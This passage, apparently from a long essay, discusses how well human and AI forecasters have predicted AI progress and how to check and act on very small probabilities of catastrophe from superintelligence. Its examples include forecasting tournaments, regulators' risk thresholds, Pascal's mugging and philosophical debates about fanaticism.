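| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters expected the slowest. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives likelihood ratios between about 2 and 4 in the experts' favour. Their product is about 65, but multiplying them treats the four results as independent. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to one.

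The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not occur. On questions about unlikely events, someone who always answers zero gets an excellent score until one of the events happens. A good average score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a person can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

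Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Adopting the views of the most accurate forecasters therefore cannot settle the dispute over extinction.

One reason may be that worried and unworried people gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions. If both sides give an event 30%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the event favours neither side if it happens. A more useful question in the tournament, because the groups answered it differently, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, that favours the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, that favours the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Even the nine to one would be evidence about who understands the speed of AI progress, and only indirectly about who is right on extinction.

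### Forecasts of AI since 2025

More recent forecasts mostly erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

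Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but two of the five forecasts he could check were still too slow. Forecasts from an earlier survey were more accurate on some of the same subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines that survey, in which 421 people, most of them recruited by a group that writes about AI, made predictions for the end of 2025. The table compares some forecasts from both sources with the results.

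| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025, survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026, Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025, survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of two AI companies, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
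| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem, 2025, survey median | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast several benchmarks closely, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who forecast AI's abilities well can still misjudge how the rest of the world will react.

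### The Millennium Prize problems

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

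Todd notes that in September OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Events that calibrated forecasters put at 5% happen one time in twenty, so this one happening doesn't show that the 5% was absurd. How much it counts against the forecasters depends on the forecast you compare theirs with. If a rival said 50%, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.05, or ten to one in the rival's favour. A reader who had trusted the forecasters four times as much as the rival should now trust the rival two and a half times as much as the forecasters. If the rival had said 10%, the ratio would be only two to one.

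The ratio also has to cover the questions on which nothing happened, which articles about failed forecasts tend to leave out. Suppose the forecasters gave 5% to each of twenty independent events, the rival gave 50% to each, and one event occurred. The forecasters' probability for that exact record is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 1.9%. The rival's is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The complete record favours the forecasters by nearly 20,000 to one, although the one event that occurred, taken alone, favours the rival by ten to one.

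In this case there are other misses in the same direction, and together they suggest a bias. The misses on the olympiad, FrontierMath and the prize problems share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than three independent misses would be, but a forecaster who still gives a 5% chance to the next major advance in AI mathematics should probably raise it. Alexander reports that some forecasting experts do not think there is a problem.

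### Why errors about speed may not carry over

These misses were about when AI would gain certain abilities, whereas probabilities for outcomes after ASI are conditional on AI already having them. Someone might give ASI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and extinction a 5% chance if it does, which together contribute 0.5% to their overall probability of extinction. If the news from mathematics persuades them to raise the 10% to 40%, that contribution becomes 2%, but the 5% can stay the same. They should raise the 5% only if they think an early ASI is more dangerous than a late one, as many LEAP panelists did.

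Forecasting AI progress also takes different skills from forecasting outcomes after superintelligence. Todd attributes much of the error to forecasting halfway between an older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and to overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can correct both mistakes by reading the trend data properly, but there is no data on how often superintelligent systems obey their developers.

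*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes a similar argument about politics and culture. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to be followed by models that write notes to themselves and then by agents. He was largely wrong to expect a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, has been roughly right about technical progress, but in it China merges its AI efforts by mid-2026, whereas Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. Who controls an ASI, and whether governments would try to dismantle one, are also mostly political questions.

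Nardo's examples come from one person's forecasts, so they can't show how general the pattern is, but Epoch AI's survey suggests the same pattern. Three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes once machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The respondents forecast benchmark results well, but that isn't evidence for or against the probabilities they gave for those outcomes.

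Superforecasters who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may have confused "hard to imagine" with "improbable", and they could be making the same mistake about what happens after ASI. But this would be a reason to raise the probability of every outcome they find hard to imagine, including the very good ones and the catch-all, not just extinction.

### Checks that need no outcome

We can check a person's credences for contradictions long before ASI exists. A contradiction means that at least one of the credences is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Consistent credences can also all be wrong, so passing a consistency check doesn't show that a forecast is good.

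The easiest consistency check is to compare estimates for different periods. Ruth could estimate, on different days, the chance that AI systems will have killed nearly everyone within one year of ASI, within ten years and within fifty. Her figures must not fall as the period gets longer, and the differences between them should also match her beliefs. If she says 6% for ten years and 6.1% for fifty, she implies a chance of only 0.1/94, or about 1 in 940, that this will happen in the next forty years if it hasn't happened in the first ten. Perhaps she thinks that an AI system would act early or never. If not, she needs to revise one of the two figures.

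Conditional forecasts allow a stricter test, because the overall probability must equal the average of the probabilities with and without ASI, weighted by the chance of each case. A person who gives a worldwide dictatorship in 2060 a 12% chance with ASI and a 2% chance without, and who puts the chance of ASI at 50%, should give an overall figure of 7%. If they answer 3% when asked directly, their answers are inconsistent. To keep both conditional figures and the 3%, they would have to lower the chance of ASI to 10%. A reader who doesn't know their P(ASI) can still check that the overall figure lies between the two conditional ones.

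A third test changes only the wording. Ruth could ask for the chance that most people survive as well as the chance that they don't, or state the same credence once as a percentage and once as "1 in X". The public survey that produced both 5% and 1 in 15 million for extinction is an extreme example of failing this test. When two wordings produce different answers, the person should work out what each wording made them think of before averaging the answers, because averaging straight away discards what the difference could show.

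Such tests work only if the questions are answered separately. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial AI forecaster, explains that the system forecasts both branches of a condition together because separate runs can diverge. Joint forecasting is a sensible way to produce a consistent final list, but in a test the divergence is useful because it shows how unstable the estimates were. Ruth should answer separately, then reconcile the figures.

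Credences can also be inconsistent over time. If Ruth expects to revise a credence in a particular direction, she should do so now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that she reacts too slowly to evidence. Another test detects reacting too much. For someone who updates correctly, the squares of all future changes in a credence *p* should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting credence of 10%, the limit is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Suppose a person starts there, and their estimate of extinction then swings between 5% and 15% with each month's news. Each full swing adds 0.01, so after ten months the total is already more than they should expect over a lifetime. Because the limit is an average, someone who updates correctly can exceed it in an unusual year, but someone who exceeds it year after year is probably overreacting to news.

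### Predicting other forecasters' answers

Karger and colleagues wanted a new kind of tournament for long-term debates that stall because nobody can reliably weigh conflicting claims. In one method, called reciprocal scoring, the organisers form two groups of similar skill and pay each person for accurately predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to try hard and reason well, each person's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the outcome. The organisers can pay out as soon as both groups have finished, even if the question is about the year 2100. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

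The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that payment depends on agreement. A participant who believes the risk of extinction is 2%, but expects the other group to say 0.4%, earns most by writing 0.4%. The 2024 survey on mathematics shows how much this could distort answers. If pay had depended on matching other researchers, someone who privately expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 would have had to answer 2054. Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless answers, but it doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares.

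The makeup of the group also matters, because superforecasters who had to predict the experts' median could have learned that experts worry more and answered accordingly, without changing their own minds. A simple improvement is to ask everyone for both their own credence and their prediction of the group's. Someone who answers 2% and predicts 0.4% for the group knows, or thinks they know, something the others don't, and the organisers can ask what it is.

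Agreement between forecasters that seem independent has the same limits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecaster for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, and it answered 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similar answers are reassuring about the method's consistency. But the first system based its explanation on a chain of requirements that must all be met, and this kind of argument easily produces probabilities that are too low. It also called the goal an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If all three forecasters ignored futures in which ASI arrives before 2040, their estimates could agree and still be too low.

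### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters matter to this problem because they can answer far more questions than people can, and some are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores them on questions about real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters still led. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

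The comparison may have missed a small difference. It also relies on predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to extend their scores to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the old baseline and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

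A contest with current human forecasters had a similar result. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

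Good Judgment's other objection matters more for ASI. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems are given the market price. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it was nearly copying them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. A system can therefore score well by copying a good price, but most outcomes after ASI have no such price.

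The questions about ASI are also conditional. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood the task. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Telling a model to reason conditionally may not help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a superforecaster's instructions for working with conditional odds on models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o1. The instructions made the average Brier score worse by 0.023, on scores of around 0.217.

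Conditional answers are also easy to misread as claims about causes. Governments might sign a treaty limiting ASI only after a frightening accident. In that case, the chance of catastrophe given a treaty could be higher than the chance without one, even if the treaty makes everyone safer. To isolate the treaty's effect, a forecaster would have to compare worlds with and without the treaty that had the same accident. Ten yes-or-no facts like the accident produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than a human team could work through, but an AI system could.

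The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI systems can do this well. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again as often as they like. This lets them measure the probabilities with and without the change, which nobody can do for a treaty on ASI. A system that fails in the game would be hard to trust on the real question, but even one that succeeds might fail in the real world, because an ASI could do things that no game allows.

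Better average scores also won't show whether a system's smallest probabilities are accurate. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, which barely differ between a system that gave 1% to an event that didn't happen and one that gave it one in a million. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and rates both its systems and its rivals' highly, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these systems sometimes misapply probability and put too much weight on their own reasoning. Both errors do the most damage when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

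AI systems are, however, well suited to coherence tests. A person remembers earlier answers, but a researcher can ask a model the same question about an ASI leaving Earth in a hundred fresh sessions, varying the dates, conditions and wording. If the answers range from 0.001% to 3%, the model has no settled estimate, and its median answer deserves little more trust than Ruth's first "one in a million".

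## Deciding what to do about very small probabilities

A one-in-a-million chance is close to nothing as a belief, but it can matter a great deal in a decision. If an event with that probability would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average, weighted by probability, of everyone dying and nobody dying. Still, a government that would spend heavily to prevent 8,000 certain deaths needs a reason to spend nothing on this risk.

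Gowers's figure of eight million lives for a 0.1% cut comes from the same calculation. It is correct only if he means 0.1 percentage points, for example a cut from 10% to 9.9%. But "0.1%" could also mean a thousandth of the existing risk. In that case, the cut would save about 800,000 lives in expectation if the risk fell from 10% to 9.99%, and eight if the risk started at one in a million.

### When the exact number matters

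Suppose an ASI runs most of a country's power stations and hospitals, and the government could build a backup system that people can operate without it. The backup costs $1 billion. If the ASI left Earth and there was no backup, the damage would be $5 trillion. Building it pays, on average, if the probability of departure is above the break-even point:

cost / loss prevented = $1 billion / $5 trillion = 1 in 5,000

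The government should build the backup if the probability is 1%, because it would save $50 billion in expectation, but not if the probability is one in a million, because it would save only $5 million. Officials who disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 3% don't need to settle the question, because both figures are far above the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000.

The choice would be different if the same backup also worked when people dismantled the ASI, an outcome to which Ruth gave a 2% probability. That outcome alone would make the backup worth $100 billion in expectation, so the government should then build it whether the probability that the ASI leaves is 1% or one in a million.

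An enormous loss can also make the difference irrelevant. The last row of the table is for a safety test that would eliminate the risk of an ASI killing everyone, with each of eight billion lives valued at $1 million.

| What $1 billion buys | Break-even probability | At 1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, useful only if the ASI leaves | 1 in 5,000 | Build | Don't build |
| Backup, also useful if people dismantle the ASI | Already passed | Build | Build |
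| Test that removes a risk of extinction | 1 in 8 million | Test | Test |

Few tests eliminate a risk entirely. If this one removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 8,000. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at one in a million should then again make different choices from each other.

The size of the loss also needs an estimate, which can be made before any disaster happens. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

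### What regulators mean by one in a million

Safety regulators also use the figure of one in a million. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an individual's risk of death of one in a million per year as the boundary of what is "broadly acceptable". The highest risk it considers tolerable is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE describes one in a million as very small compared with the background risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

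A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person the same risk as one year at HSE's boundary, but that boundary is for risks to individuals, and extinction would kill everyone at once. If eight billion people each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk over a year, about 8,000 would die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. Regulators could study those deaths and tighten the rules. With extinction, there is a 999,999 in a million chance that nobody dies, but otherwise nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Future generations would also be lost, which many people think makes extinction far worse than eight billion separate deaths.

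The period a probability covers also matters. A one-in-a-million risk each year adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over an 80-year life. If companies switched on a new ASI every week, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the risk would be about 1 in 19,000 per year.

HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people together. It suggests that the risk from a major industrial site should be considered intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 per year. For exactly 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths per year. Keeping the same expected deaths for an event that kills eight billion people would set the limit at about one in 800 billion per year. HSE never meant its rule for extinction, and this extrapolates too far to be a serious standard. But the result is nearly a million times smaller than the number people usually borrow from HSE.

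### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by large losses seems reasonable for power stations, but *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates how this kind of calculation can lead to implausible conclusions. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that this is true and that he will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

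Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

He could have kept it by giving the mugger's story a probability of zero, but that would violate Cromwell's rule. He could also have lowered his credence as the promise grew. Earlier in the conversation he gave the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying a modest sum, but a much lower chance of producing 20,000 livres, because he doubted the man had that much. To be safe against every offer, he would have to lower his credence at least as fast as the promise grew, by a factor of at least 1,000 for a promise 1,000 times larger. That is sensible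 for claims about having money but harder to justify for magic, since a being who can add a quadrillion days to a life may find it just as easy to add a quintillion.

Pascal also assumes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If no life could be worth more to him than a billion happy days, the mugger's best offer would have an expected value of one ten-millionth of a day. Economists often assume such a ceiling on utility, the measure of an outcome's value used in making choices.

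A ceiling on utility protects people from muggers with extravagant promises, but it also makes risking extinction for the sake of an ASI utopia look worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs a risk of extinction against explosive economic growth. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology unless the risk can be eliminated. The result reverses only if utility at each moment can grow without limit, since vast wealth can then outweigh extinction.

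*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves Bostrom's story to a present-day pub, where a stranger asks for a pint of beer, because some readers may feel that the magic in the original makes it irrelevant to real decisions. The argument for buying the beer uses plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how an everyday action might, with a minute probability, affect that future.

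### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Pascal could then keep his credence and change only how he decides. Monton argues that people who don't follow this rule will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death needlessly.

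Monton's two examples are Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game. In the second, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, because 1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4 and 1/8 × $8 all equal $1. The total is infinite, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only 1 in 512.

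Monton's main reason is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a bet until the results average out, but no one can repeat the mugger's bet often enough. A person who took it every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever winning. Wilkinson (2022, *In defense of fanaticism*) replies that moral choices are different, because countless people make them and the world benefits from the combined result. This reply works better for charitable donations than for ASI, because if one ASI kills everybody, no successful gambles elsewhere on Earth can make up for it.

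The most obvious difficulty is choosing a cut-off. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Ruth's credence in the ASI leaving Earth is almost exactly at that threshold. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists among the main objections to rounding down that any threshold is arbitrary and that it is implausible for the principles of good choice to change at some particular probability. It also distinguishes rounding down a known chance, as in a lottery, from rounding down a low credence that reflects uncertainty about the world. Credences about ASI are of the second kind. Argument error makes a tiny credence more likely to be too low than too high, so rounding it down to zero moves it in the wrong direction.

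In some decisions, every possible outcome has a probability below the cut-off. Pruss (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and pays the player that many dollars. If the largest number is two million, the average prize is about $1 million, and only one of the roughly two million possible results loses the player money. But each result has a probability below one in a million, so someone who ignores everything below that cut-off has nothing left to consider. They could instead ignore results only until the combined probability of those ignored reaches one in a million. Pruss objects that this rule doesn't determine which results to ignore.

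Whether an outcome falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely a person divides the outcomes. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post on a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, explains that the probability of an asteroid striking on a particular date can fall below a cut-off that the probability of a pandemic at any time this century would exceed. The same problem applies to extinction by ASI. If it has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly, the chance for each day is about 1 in 365,000, and Buffon's rule would dismiss extinction on every day of the decade.

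Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states stop caring how improbable or how bad those states are. Suppose two designs for a superintelligence are equally useful and cost the same, but one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and the other a one-in-a-trillion chance. Someone who rounds both chances to zero has no reason to choose the safer design.

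Small risks also add up. If each car journey has a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that a seat belt would make survivable, a driver who ignores any risk below one in a million on each journey will never wear one. Over 40,000 journeys, the total risk is 1 in 250. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests judging such habits by their overall risk. It concludes that wearing a seat belt is sensible, but that this doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of something wonderful.

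### A better way to ignore extremes

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) fix the cut-off by applying it to the ends of the range of outcomes. Under their rule, tail discounting, a person ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best, then ignores a small probability at each end, say one in a million, except to break ties. In Pruss's game, this removes only about two outcomes at the bottom and two at the top, so the player can see that the game is worth playing. Splitting an outcome into several equally good versions makes no difference, because the versions stay together in the ranking. The tie-break also favours the safer ASI design.

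Tail discounting still treats small risks very differently from small reductions in large risks. If extinction has a probability of one in a million, it falls within the ignored tail, so removing the risk counts only as a tie-breaker. If extinction has a probability of 10%, most of that 10% lies outside the ignored tail, so lowering it by one in a million counts in full. Both reductions save 8,000 lives in expectation. The rule therefore still counts the work of people who think that ASI is quite dangerous but that they can hardly change the risk.

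Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend the rule they repaired, because they think it leads to an especially implausible reluctance to take small risks for large gains.

### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

Wilkinson imagines a person with $2,000 to give away. With that money, one charity would be certain to save one person from dying of malaria. The other researches a speculative way of running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research will almost surely fail, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours funding the research, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

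Wilkinson defends a claim he calls Fanaticism, although his first reaction is "Surely not". The claim is that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any modest benefit, some finite benefit is so large that a gamble with that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest benefit for certain. Most people who accept this do so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson argues for it from weaker assumptions, so rejecting expected value theory isn't enough to avoid the conclusion.

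One of Wilkinson's arguments starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. It seems better still to save vastly more lives with a probability that is lower by the same slight amount. Repeating this step enough times leads to a gamble that almost always saves nobody. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that people can reject this argument by saying that, at some point, no increase in the benefit makes up for a slightly lower chance. He therefore offers further arguments, including one that people who reject Fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on events those choices can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt.

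Wilkinson also doubts that the feeling of absurdity is good evidence. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1% as zero probably don't have reliable intuitions about one in a quadrillion. But this is a reason to doubt every intuition about tiny probabilities, including the ones that make each step of his argument attractive.

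### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of comparing such gambles has a strange consequence. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
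|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | One in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worth making, but a person who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The person could refuse one of the trades, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that permit this "timid". Or the person could accept every trade, giving up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one, which they call "reckless". The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

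The proof works for any certain benefit and needs no particular numbers. If a theory isn't timid, some larger benefit always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so a series of gambles, each better than the last, can bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain benefit, and the theory is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it looks like the safest choice, conflicts with accepting a series of clear improvements. Suppose someone says that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. The 10% chance can be split into a 9.9% chance and a 0.1% chance, each of saving 1,000 lives. Saving 10,000 lives in the first case and 999 in the second would clearly be better. After 1,000 such changes, each saving ten times as many lives in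 the first case and one fewer in the second, there is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise none are saved. Each change was an improvement, so the result is better than the original 10% chance, and the person's judgement was wrong.

Recklessness has problems too. It conflicts with the principle that a gamble cannot be better than all of its possible results. For example, someone who values money without limit would have to consider the St. Petersburg game better than any prize it could pay. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs any finite benefit. Under a common approach to moral uncertainty, even someone who gives reckless theories very little credence has to act recklessly.

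Philosophers disagree about which consequence to accept. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to a moderate position apply only to its less plausible versions and that others apply to fanaticism too, so people needn't worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

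Most decisions about ASI don't depend on settling this question. Even Ruth's smallest credence, 1 in 10,000, is a trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger. A person can refuse to pay muggers and still build the backup system if its break-even probability is low enough.

### Working rules

A person should decide how likely an outcome is before deciding what to do about it. Pascal can give the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion and still keep his wallet, either because he puts a limit on how valuable an outcome can be or because he ignores probabilities below some cut-off. The same credence may also be needed for many decisions. If the government records the probability of the ASI's departure as zero because a backup was too expensive, it will have the wrong number when someone invents a backup that costs a thousandth as much.

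For the same reason, nobody should lower an estimate because they dislike what follows from it. Suppose an engineer gives extinction a 1% chance, hears that this would justify stopping a project they love, and then says one in a million. They have cut their estimate by a factor of about 10,000 without any new evidence about what an ASI would do. An unwelcome implication is a good reason to recheck the estimate, but the engineer should be as ready to find that it was too low as that it was too high. Likewise, someone who wants more money for safety research shouldn't raise their estimate to support the case for funding.

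A small chance of a good result should also be compared with any equally supported chance of a bad one. Pascal has no evidence that the mugger is more likely to reward him for giving up the wallet than some other magical being is to reward him for keeping it. If those chances are equal, they cancel, leaving only the 10 livres to consider, so he should keep the wallet. In real decisions, the chances are seldom exactly equal. A year's delay for extra testing might have a three-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-a-million chance of causing it by letting a less careful company build ASI first. The delay would then reduce the probability of extinction by two in a million, saving 16,000 lives in expectation. Imagining an opposite effect doesn't cancel the original one if there is better evidence for the original.

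Finally, it is worth asking whether more research could change the decision. Ruth gives the ASI's departure about 1 in 10,000, so a backup that is useful only in that case would save about $500 million in expectation and isn't worth $1 billion. But she also gives her argument a 5% chance of failing, and the probability would then be 1 in 500. At 1 in 500 the backup would save $10 billion, a gain of $9 billion after paying for it. A study that could reveal for certain whether her argument fails would therefore be worth up to

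0.05 × $9 billion = $450 million

The same study would be worth nothing for a backup that the government should build anyway in case people dismantle the ASI. Pascal also gains little from research, because he would have to find evidence of magical powers before the mugger leaves and has no idea where to look.
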